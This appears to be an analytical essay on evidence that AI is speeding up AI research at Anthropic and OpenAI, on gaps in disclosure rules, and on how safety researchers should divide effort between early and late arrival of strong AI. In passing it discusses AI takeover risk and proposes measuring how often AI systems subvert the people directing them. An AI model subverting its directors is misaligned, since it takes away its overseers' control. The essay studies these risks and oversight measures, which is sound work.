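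METR's published case centres on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, though METR also based its judgement on evidence the public cannot see. The figure of 1.9 times the earlier rate comes from this index. Its 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not uncertainty from the choice of models or from assumptions about how hard the tests are. METR tried other assumptions about difficulty, which gave answers from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

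When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case including them would distort the comparison and 1.9 would be more accurate.

Most of the team estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. That is a wide range to plan around, since a year of progress at the old rate could take anywhere from about four to nine months. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, whose results a program or a language model can grade. Work that is harder to define may have sped up less.

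METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. Other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found nothing that would clearly stop research from accelerating further over the next year. This may be METR's most important finding, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

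Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR had the right to say that Anthropic had done so. METR could state its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing it as confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's table of redacted evidence describes the kinds of information missing, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

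Anthropic has a serious reason not to publish details. A detailed account of how to double the speed of AI research would help other companies do it, which would give everyone less warning. But this reason gets stronger as research gets faster, so companies that follow it will publish less as outsiders' need for the information grows.

### What Anthropic had told the public in August

Three months earlier, Anthropic had written in its own published risk report that AI had sped up the company's work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in that version implied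 a speed-up of 1.97.

METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an AP story by Chan and Huamani (2026). "Less than two" could describe 1.1 as well as 1.97.

The difference mattered because Anthropic has committed in its safety policy to a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company meets this threshold when progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk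 of catastrophe, but thought the company might already have crossed its early warning threshold by then.

Much of the thirteen-month delay between the start of the faster growth and METR's estimate was unavoidable, since a change of pace shows up only after several new models. But by August Anthropic had estimated that progress was close to twice as fast as before, and had a good idea of how uncertain that estimate was. At 1.9 times the old speed, the three months until METR's report brought as much progress as nearly six months had before.

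Evidence of the speed-up was public before it surprised people in November. Mowshowitz points to system cards, the documents that Anthropic publishes with its models. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and a card for one of its Haiku models put it at about 1.7. Yet the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and METR's own team had not expected much acceleration. METR's figure of 1.9 was only a little higher than Anthropic's, but people took it more seriously because it came from outsiders who had access and no shares to sell. Warning time starts when people are persuaded by the evidence, so a credible source can lengthen it even without new findings.

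### Was AI the cause?

The cause of the speedup affects how much warning outsiders can expect next time. If companies sped up by buying more chips, their pace depends on money and factories, and outsiders can partly track both. If AI caused it, each better model may speed up work on the next one, and outsiders would see little of this.

Tadepalli doubts METR's figure of 80%. METR ruled out computing power for training as the explanation, but not the computing power researchers use for experiments. A model by Greenblatt implies that if computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks such growth is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. He expects this growth to matter about as much as AI's direct help.

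By his reasoning, AI is partly responsible for the extra experiments, since its help makes them worth paying for. But the distinction still matters for the future, because Anthropic can double its experiments only by buying chips or taking them from other work, and it can't keep doing that every few months.

Tadepalli also distrusts the staff polls. In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said on average that AI made them about twelve times faster in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but Tadepalli and Cotra had each used it to show that AI alone could explain the acceleration. Tadepalli had reduced the figure to seven in his own calculation, but he now thinks even that is absurd, because it implies that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI.

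His figures fit a rule that making every researcher s times faster has the same effect as having s² times as many. At seven times the speed, 1/49 of the staff, about 2%, could do as much work as the full staff did before. At twelve times the speed, Anthropic could lose more than 99% of its researchers and still do as much as before. He suspects that few of them would agree.

OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. By the same rule, a speed-up of √(1/0.6), or about 1.3 times, would offset losing 40% of the staff. GPT-5.2 is a sensible baseline for explaining an acceleration that began in late 2025, although the comparison leaves out what GPT-5.2 itself already contributed.

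If each researcher works 1.3 times as fast, overall progress in Greenblatt's model is only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Multiplying the larger figure by the 1.24 from extra experiments gives about 1.4, which is well short of 1.9 but matches METR's estimate with all developers included. So the dispute about the cause depends partly on the dispute about the size. Ordinary causes and modest help from AI could explain a true acceleration of 1.4, but for 1.9 something else must have contributed, and AI is the obvious candidate. Tadepalli expects AI's effect to be somewhat larger than the survey suggests.

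He also points to Google DeepMind, which has caught up with its rivals on public benchmarks this year. If having the best internal models were decisive for research, a company with weaker ones should have fallen further behind.

Nostalgebraist proposes another cause, which is training models at large scale to reason before answering. OpenAI began doing this in 2024, and progress in its models roughly doubled in speed. Nobody credited coding agents, which weren't good enough yet. Anthropic showed no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, so it may have adopted the same method later. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably mattered at the start, so its disagreement with nostalgebraist mostly concerns 2026. The next year of data should help to settle it, because Anthropic's scores should keep rising along the new, steeper line if it only caught up with an existing method,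 and the line should get steeper still if AI is driving the change.

Brinsa reports that even Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI. Full disclosure would have given outsiders a better estimate but would not have settled the question.

### OpenAI's figures on its own research

OpenAI has published more numbers about its research than Anthropic, though it chose and collected them itself. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that by mid-August the company's agents were doing 3.1 days' worth of work for every day of human work. The median researcher was spending over $600 a day on agents, and the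 top tenth over $7,000.

In November a second post, also called *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), put the median researcher's use at $2,400 a day at list prices, though OpenAI may not have calculated the two posts' figures in the same way. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied a lot with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those in writing the code that serves models to users.

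The success rate is hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. It may rise because the agents improve or because people learn what to ask them, and it could fall while the agents improve if researchers give them harder work. Days of agent work also measure effort rather than results. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to be slower than these figures suggest, because research has many possible bottlenecks and people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

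OpenAI's numbers therefore measure how fast automation is spreading, while METR's estimate is of how fast models are improving. Judging how much warning is left requires both for the same company. The public has an overall rate for Anthropic but little of the detail behind it. It has a lot of detail about daily work at OpenAI, but no outside team has published an estimate like METR's of how much faster OpenAI's models are improving.

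### A change of pace that stayed hidden for nine months

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers measure how well it does this on text that wasn't in its training data, using either perplexity or its logarithm, called the loss. A lower value of either means better predictions. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely options.

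Companies had mostly kept these numbers secret. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He accepted that this would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka called the release "great and rare transparency" and was glad to finally have evidence from a closed company that pretraining was still improving.

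Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR analysed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). It covers thirteen models since GPT-3.5, all tested on OpenAI's own code. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity was falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

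Outsiders couldn't plot this line until nine months after it bent, but some knew enough to guess why. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) recalls that OpenAI had famously failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, human researchers did most of the work, and the results arrived together when OpenAI solved its problems. If so, the loss should return to a slower decline once the company has used up the backlog.

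The shape of the graph may also be an artefact of the measurement, a worry of Toby Ord's that Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI admits that it has little test data, and its newer models divide text into pieces differently from the oldest ones, which can change the score. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the bend.

A bigger problem is that progress may not show up in the loss at all. The loss barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although later training in reasoning made OpenAI's models far more capable. An official who watched only this number would have been reassured during some of the fastest progress in the field's history. More recently, the loss improved much faster while two broad indexes of ability stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet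 och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR, in a note of 5 December, offered a hypothesis to explain this mismatch, which is that models might differ in how well they use longer outputs.

### What would give outsiders more warning

OpenAI's release prompted a similar one from Anthropic, whose chief science officer published the company's loss curve on 4 December, after Mowshowitz called for it on 30 November. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praised Pachocki for sharing data that companies rarely reveal, but argued that companies could easily game a limit based on loss. Voluntary disclosure can evidently spread within two weeks, but a company can stop publishing at any time, and it has the most reason to stop when it pulls ahead of its competitors.

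Regular measures of research automation would be more useful than occasional essays. Chan and colleagues propose more than a dozen, including how researchers spend their time, how often AI systems subvert the people directing them, and how a company divides its computing power. A record of computing power would have settled much of Tadepalli's dispute with METR by showing whether Anthropic had expanded its experiments.

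For sensitive figures, the same paper suggests confidential reports to governments, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide a large speedup at one company. If one of four equal companies doubles its speed and the others don't change, the industry's average speed rises by only 25%. Officials would need each company's figures, even if nobody else saw them.

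Outside assessors can find errors as well as information a company hasn't disclosed. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report for February 2026, in which the company argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion, mainly because of later evidence, but thought the report did not support it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

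METR was inside Anthropic because the company invited it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both endorsed outside evaluators at leading companies, but neither could force a rival to accept them. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the unredacted report, so that at least some officials could read what METR read.

Whistleblower protection would have helped less in this case. It works best when an employee knows of a clear danger or a broken law. The secret here was a number just below two, with wide uncertainty, in a report whose public version was arguably accurate. An employee who disclosed it would have risked a career to reveal only that progress was somewhat faster than people thought. Protection would matter more if a company concealed a dangerous test result or lied to its assessors.

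### The duties already in force

California and the European Union both regulate the largest AI models, but neither requires a company to tell anyone how fast its models are improving.

| Duty | In effect since | Who is told | What it would have shown about Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | January 2026 | State emergency office | Probably that the company judged the risk low |
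| California: a report with each new frontier model | January 2026 | The public | Nothing about models kept inside |
| California: critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | January 2026 | State emergency office | Nothing, since faster research is not an incident |
| EU: notice of a model that passes 10²⁵ operations in training, within two weeks | August 2025 | European Commission | That a large model existed |
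| EU: risk assessments and serious incidents for such models | August 2025 | European Commission | Little until release |
| US securities law: material risks, when a company offers shares to the public | Long before modern AI | Investors and the public | That it might soon meet its own threshold |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act comes closest to what outsiders need, because it covers models that a company uses only internally. But it requires summaries of risk, not of how fast research is moving. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, so an honest summary could have been reassuring while research was running at almost twice its old speed. The public would not have seen that summary, because the Act exempts such summaries from the state's public records law.

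The Act may also miss many important models. It covers those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Kaplan writes that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. A threshold based on computing power becomes less useful as companies learn to build better models with less of it, and AI research is getting better at this.

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules for large models. But those rules apply to models on the European market, so they largely don't cover a company that uses a model purely for internal work and offers no product that depends on it. Anthropic could use an unreleased model for months to build its successor and have to tell the Commission little about either.

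California and the EU both protect some whistleblowers. California's special protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the state's Act. A researcher who only noticed that training was going twice as fast would probably not qualify. Since August 2026, the EU has protected people who report breaches of its AI Act, but the Act does not prohibit fast progress.

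Chan and Huamani report that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. But the plainest public warning came because of a federal law unrelated to AI safety, which requires companies preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic was, to tell investors about material risks. In early November, Anthropic disclosed in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, concluded from the published evidence that the company had already crossed it.

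A small change to California's law could have given the state this information sooner. If companies had to report their estimated rate of progress every three months, with the evidence and uncertainty, a state official could have had Anthropic's estimate of 1.97 by early autumn. Its value as a warning would have depended on who else the official could tell and whether any of them had already decided how to respond to such an estimate.

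## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

Researchers and officials can't count on a useful warning, so they have to choose what to work on before they know when strong AI will come. Some work helps mainly if strong AI comes soon, such as writing an emergency plan for the people who run AI companies today. Other work, such as founding a new field of research, needs a decade to produce results. A simple rule would divide people between the two by probability, so that if early arrival had a 20% chance, 20% of them would do the work that helps mainly in that case.

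That rule leaves out leverage, which is how much a given effort achieves if a particular timeline is correct. If strong AI arrives in 2028, the people working on safety today will have done a large share of all the safety work ever done. If it arrives in 2045, thousands more may have joined them, and one person's work today will probably matter less. Cotton-Barratt turned this comparison into a formula in his 2015 paper.

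### What one more year of work is worth

The formula relies on an argument that Cotton-Barratt made a year earlier in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. The argument concerns problems that people need to solve only once, such as proving a theorem or designing an economical fusion reactor. Each has a difficulty D, which is the total work needed to solve it. Any smaller amount of work achieves nothing. We often don't know D even to the nearest factor of ten.

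A rough way to express this ignorance is to pick a lowest plausible difficulty, x, and a highest, y, and to treat every doubling between them as equally likely to contain D. The chance of success after a total of z units of work is then:

ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

For example, suppose a safeguard will take between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years. Increasing effort from 100 to 200 researcher-years raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points. Increasing it from 10,000 to 20,000 adds the same 10 points but requires a hundred times as much additional work.

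One more unit of work therefore adds 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/x)) to the chance of success. In the example, an extra researcher-year adds about 0.014 percentage points when the total is 1,000, and a tenth of that when the total is 10,000. The relevant total is all the work done by the time people need the solution, including future work. Cotton-Barratt calls this total r, so the value of one more unit is proportional to 1/r.

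This approximation fails if we know more about the problem. If a task includes 1,000 researcher-years of routine work, the first 999 can't finish it. If a slow but certain method would take 100,000 researcher-years, success becomes much more likely as the total approaches that figure. The problem may also have no solution, in which case we should multiply the value of the work by the chance that one exists.

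### The first model

Cotton-Barratt compared two problems. S is making roughly human-level AI safe if it comes within twenty years of 2015, and L is making it safe if it comes in the fifty years after that. The value of one more unit of work on S, divided by the value of one more unit on L, is:

v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]

- v is the value of one more unit of work aimed at that problem.
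- p is the probability that we will face the problem.
- n is how relevant a unit of work done now will prove to be, compared with work done just before the AI arrives. It is usually higher for S, because we can see the near future more clearly.
- r is all the work that people will have done on the problem by the time they need the solution, weighted by relevance. L is on top in this ratio because value falls as r rises.

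Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where Cotton-Barratt worked, estimated the three ratios. Their median for p(S)/p(L) was 0.22, so early arrival seemed less than a quarter as likely as late arrival. They thought that work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival as to late arrival, and that the late problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying the ratios gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so by these estimates one more researcher would do about three times as much good by preparing for early arrival as by preparing for late arrival.

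### When today's work attracts more work

The first model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do. But a good paper can attract students, who write papers and attract more students. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that this effect drives all of the field's growth. Total work on each problem then grows exponentially, so adding 1% to the total now leaves it 1% higher forever.

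With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase is worth the same whatever the total, so the arrival date no longer matters. What matters is how large a percentage one unit of work adds, which depends on how much people have already done, h. The formula becomes:

v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [h(L)/h(S)]

The median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much past work as the early one, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so in this model late-focused work is about one and a half times as valuable as early-focused work.

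The models disagree because they make opposite assumptions about how work on the late problem grows. Suppose people have done 300 researcher-years of work on it, and the total will reach 30,000 before strong AI arrives. In the first model, one extra year now is still one year at the end, or 0.003% of the total. In the second, it raises the total by 0.33% now and by the same percentage at the end, which is about 100 researcher-years. Cotton-Barratt chose the two assumptions to err in different directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He thought the second unrealistic partly because it lets a field grow exponentially until the AI arrives.

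Very few people supplied the numbers:

| Ratio | Number of estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | 8, after a discussion | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | 5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | 5 | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S) | 5 | 1 to 10 | 3 |

Combining the lowest estimates gives 0.12 in the first model, and combining the highest gives 153. Any one person may not have held either combination, but Cotton-Barratt warned that switching from one colleague's figures to another's could reverse the conclusion. He concluded only that the two kinds of work are of broadly similar value, and that neither is thousands of times better than the other. An unusually good project of one kind can therefore be worth more than an ordinary project of the other.

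Value depends on 1/r, so we should average 1/r over the possible futures rather than use the median or average of r. If the total is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000 units, the average is 505, but one more unit is worth as much as if the total were certain to be about 20. Futures in which hardly anyone works on the problem therefore count for a lot, and AI could arrive late in some of them. One answer in the online discussion *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* pointed out that a long slump in AI could discredit the people who had warned about it, leaving the problem neglected when progress resumed.

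### The same calculation with present forecasts

To apply the models, let S be strong AI arriving by the end of 2029 and L be strong AI arriving between 2030 and 2049. The chances of S are the cautious, middle and bold estimates from earlier, and the new inputs below are illustrative. The probability left over after S and L covers strong AI arriving after 2049 or never.

To estimate r(L)/r(S), suppose that work on safety has long been growing by 25% a year. Past work then equals four times the coming year's work. Three more years bring the total to about 8 times the coming year's work, and thirteen more years bring it to about 73 times, so r(L)/r(S) is about 9. The table still uses the old median of 1.5 for n(S)/n(L). It uses 1 instead of 3 for h(L)/h(S) because much recent research concerns systems like today's.

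| | Chance of early arrival | Chance of late arrival | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10% | 60% | 2.3 | 0.17 |
| Middle | 30% | 60% | 6.8 | 0.5 |
| Bold | 50% | 40% | 17 | 1.25 |

Numbers above 1 favour early-focused work. If we take the geometric mean of the two models' results, we get about 0.6, 1.8 and 4.6. Someone with the middle forecast should favour early-focused work even though late arrival is twice as likely on that forecast, while someone with the cautious forecast should slightly favour work focused on late arrival.

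With these inputs, early-focused work is more valuable in the first model whenever p(S)/p(L) is above 1/13.5. If late arrival has a 60% chance, early-focused work is better as long as early arrival has a chance of more than about 4%. If early arrival has only a 1% chance, late-focused work would be more than four times as valuable, even in this model, which is the more favorable one to early work.

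These ratios apply only to one additional researcher. If twice as much work went into preparing for early arrival, r(S) would double and the middle figure of 6.8 would fall to 3.4. In the first model, the best division of work brings the ratio to 1. Total work on each problem, added up until the AI arrives, should then be proportional to p × n. Early arrival should get a larger share of today's work than of the work done over all time, because people in 2035 can still work on late arrival but can no longer help with an arrival in 2028.

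### Which work can wait

The idea behind n came from Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), which asked when each kind of work does the most good. Ord wrote that someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that another risk was more serious or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He called our poor view of distant problems "nearsightedness". He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

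But some work is better done early. The sooner people find out that a movement is heading in the wrong direction, the more effort they save, and Ord calls this kind of work course setting. Training, or making an organisation more efficient, improves all the work that follows. Growth can multiply effort, and Ord thought one early hour spent recruiting might well produce a hundred hours of work later. He guessed that growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much as ordinary work. He therefore recommended these for the following decade, with more research on specific risks in the decades after that.

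Ord made one exception, for long chains of research in which each step depends on the last, since adding people later may not make up for a late start. He was least certain about this factor. The business examples he knew suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

When Ord wrote this, AI experts saw a 50% chance of human-level AI by around 2040 or 2050, which left 25 to 35 years to train recruits who could then recruit others. With less time, the same reasoning leads to different priorities. A field that grows by 25% a year is about eighteen times as large after thirteen years but only twice as large after three. Nearsightedness also reduces the value of direct research less over three years, since the dangerous systems would probably resemble the ones people can study now. Preparing for 2029 therefore means mostly direct work, while preparing for 2040 still leaves time to follow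 Ord's original order.

In 2026 Ord still gives both early and late arrival a lot of weight. In his Forethought essay, he puts the median date for AI that transforms the world at 2038, with an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away and a 1 in 5 chance that it comes within five years. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect, so by his forecast a new one keeps 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. Direct work may have a further advantage now because few people are doing it. Allowing for both the chance of early arrival and this possible advantage, Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should stick with it about half the time.

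He thinks that governments and academics prepare too little for early arrival, but that specialists in AI risk may already focus on it too much, at the expense of slower projects. In an August interview summarised by the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months. He still wanted governments to build institutions and treaties that may take many years, while also hedging against early arrival.

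### What the future is worth on each timeline

Cotton-Barratt's models give averting a catastrophe the same value whenever the AI arrives. The philosopher William MacAskill and Mia Taylor question this in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a January 2026 research note from Forethought. They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research.

- **End of 2027.** One of today's leading American companies probably gets there first. Governments have done little, no binding treaty exists, and improvement in software drives a fast takeoff. Safety funders are rich, partly through shares in AI companies, but can't spend most of their money in time.
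- **End of 2035.** The United States probably still leads, though China might. Institutions have had nearly a decade to get used to AI like today's, and takeoff is probably slower.
- **End of 2045.** China and the United States are equally likely to lead. People understand the problem much better and may be able to put human-level AI to work on it for some time before superintelligence.

The benefit of reducing the risk of an AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover. MacAskill and Taylor estimated this value separately by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on there being no takeover and on the rows above it going well.

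| Taylor / MacAskill | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They think well and bargain successfully with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
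| Product | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

They make the future worth about 30% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one by Taylor's figures, and about 50% more by MacAskill's. In 2027 the main problem is that a fast takeoff could leave very few people in charge. In 2045 it is that China is more likely to lead, and both of them think extreme concentration of power much more likely there. (The note prints 0.14 for Taylor's 2045 product, but the four probabilities multiply to 0.16, so the drop after 2035 is somewhat smaller than it states.)

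Someone who could lower the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point if AI research is automated in 2035 would therefore have to lower it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. If the 2027 case is half as likely as the 2035 one, the reduction needed for the same expected benefit doubles to between 2.6 and 3.1 points.

MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately may well do better than that 30% to 50%, and should focus on early arrival. They advise funders to plan for dates closer to 2035. Like Dai, they expect skilled people to be scarcer than money on a short timeline. Effective altruism, the movement that supplies much of this money, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, it would be 2.4 to 7.5 times as large by 2035. By then, funders might also be able to pay for human-level AI researchers, which they could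 add far more quickly than human ones.

The advice changes again for people who want to make the future better if humans stay in control, for instance by preventing coups. Their work is wasted if AI takes over. MacAskill and Taylor think a takeover is less likely on longer timelines, so they tentatively suggest that such people plan for about 2045.

The two of them have little trust in their numbers. Before calculating, they expected later arrival to mean a better future, and they write that they could easily have ranked 2027 first if they had made the estimates on a different day. Their result also depends on counting only futures close to the best possible, which is why MacAskill's products are so small. Someone who only wants to prevent human extinction can ignore most of the table. For that person, the break-even is close to 1, and the case for working on early arrival is stronger than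 in the note.

Time has also passed since January, so the end of 2027 is now thirteen months away, and METR's report has made that scenario look more likely. A researcher who already works with a leading company can do a lot in thirteen months, but someone new to the subject will spend most of that time learning it.

### When preparation comes too late

The formula for logarithmic returns applies only when total work exceeds the lowest plausible difficulty of a safeguard. Below that level, it overstates the value of extra work. If the lowest plausible difficulty is 1,000 researcher-years and people can finish only 300 before strong AI arrives, one more researcher-year would achieve nothing.

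*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses an S-shaped curve instead. The chance of success barely rises with the first efforts, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty. On this curve, a small improvement in preparation does about five times as much good when the chance of success is 50% as when it is 5% or 95%. A fivefold reduction in value would cancel most of the sevenfold advantage that early-focused work has in the middle row of the earlier table.

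Even so, Cook and Corlouer found few cases in which people who expect strong AI soon should save their money for a later arrival. Saving made sense if success was very unlikely at present but a few decades of work would reach the point where further work raised the odds quickly, provided other catastrophes were unlikely to happen first. Concentrating on early arrival made sense, even with a median date of 2050, if research could not replace influence over AI developers and that influence faded or became expensive quickly. They guessed that influence loses half its value in under three years, because new companies overtake the ones whose staff will listen.

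They also calculated how fast funders should spend. For a problem of medium difficulty, they found that funders should spend an average of about 30% of the available money each year in the 2020s if the median date was 2030, 12% if it was 2040 and 10% if it was 2050. They estimated that funders were actually spending no more than 3%. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* uses a simpler model and recommends only about 3% a year, even within a few decades of the median date, so the answer depends heavily on the assumptions.

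Saving has its own risks. Cook and Corlouer based their estimate of the money available on a total of $32 billion, which included the $17 billion fortune of the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried. His company went bankrupt the following month.

The S-shaped curve also helps explain why optimists and pessimists may prepare for different arrival dates. Delaney describes both cases in *What timelines to act on*. Optimists think catastrophe is unlikely overall, and that most of the danger comes from strong AI arriving before anyone is ready. Suppose early arrival has a 30% chance and leads to catastrophe 20% of the time, while late arrival has a 60% chance and leads to catastrophe 5% of the time. Early arrival then accounts for 6 percentage points of risk and late arrival 3, so the optimist should prepare for the early case.

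Pessimists may think that early arrival is almost certain to end badly. If early arrival ends badly 98% of the time and late arrival 60% of the time, AI arrives late in nearly all the futures in which people survive. Late arrival is also much nearer to the steep part of the curve, so pessimists may do more good by preparing for it.

### Keeping the choice open

As evidence comes in, it is easier to switch from preparing for early arrival to preparing for late arrival than the reverse. Suppose a team spends three years preparing for strong AI to arrive by the end of 2029. If it doesn't, the team can start preparing for later arrival in 2030, with three years of experience and up to two decades left. If the team had instead prepared for 2045 and strong AI came in 2028, it would be too late to change plans. Delaney calls this advantage option value and counts it in favour of acting on shorter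 timelines.

The option to switch later is worth little for projects that take a fixed time. If a treaty takes fifteen years to negotiate, diplomats who start in 2030 instead of 2027 will finish in 2045 instead of 2042. Community building has the same problem. A sensible plan might therefore put most people who can switch onto preparing for early arrival, while a smaller group starts the slow projects now because nobody can speed them up later. This could still leave fewer people working on late arrival than its probability would suggest.

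The best division of effort also depends on how much early-focused work would be wasted if strong AI came late. Cotton-Barratt's models treat early and late arrival as separate problems, but MacAskill and Taylor note that people who work on short timelines build a research community that can later work on other things. The waste can still be large. Cook and Corlouer guessed that between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI did not come until 2050.

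### Weighting periods by the decisions in them

Planners may also do better to ask when people will make the most important decisions than when strong AI will arrive, as Trevor Levin (tlevin, 2026) suggests in *Timelines to what?*. Some of those decisions may come before AI automates research, and others, about what to do with that AI, may come years afterwards.

Levin takes the main figures from Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecasts imply roughly a 25% chance that AI research is fully automated by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. Greenblatt places much of the importance of decisions considerably later, with 40% of it after 2036. Levin then multiplies each period's importance by a guess at leverage. Leverage is higher in the near term because few people are working on the problem and we know which companies, politicians and methods will be involved.

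| Period | Importance of its decisions | Leverage | Importance × leverage | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13 | 13% |

Levin applies this to someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036, after which it would make no difference. In a simplified calculation, someone who skips the degree works on all the decisions up to 2036, worth 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points of importance. Someone who takes it misses the first 15 points but is 1.4 times as effective for the other 45, which comes to 63, so taking the degree is slightly better. When leverage is included, skipping the degree is better, by 87 to 60.

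Most of that reversal comes from the leverage of 3, which is the least reliable number in the table. Levin adapted it from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and admits that the multipliers may be "totally wrong". Halving the leverage to 1.5 lowers the share for decisions before 2029 from 44% to 28%. That is still nearly twice Greenblatt's 15%, but it makes the decision about the degree much closer.

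Delaney weighs the arguments informally and arrives at a simpler rule, which is to plan as if strong AI will come at the 30th percentile of your forecast. That is the end of 2029 for the middle forecast used here and the end of 2036 for the cautious one. Delaney would also have people specialise, even if they all agree on the forecast. Staff at leading AI companies and in key government posts would concentrate on the next few years, while school students would prepare for later dates.

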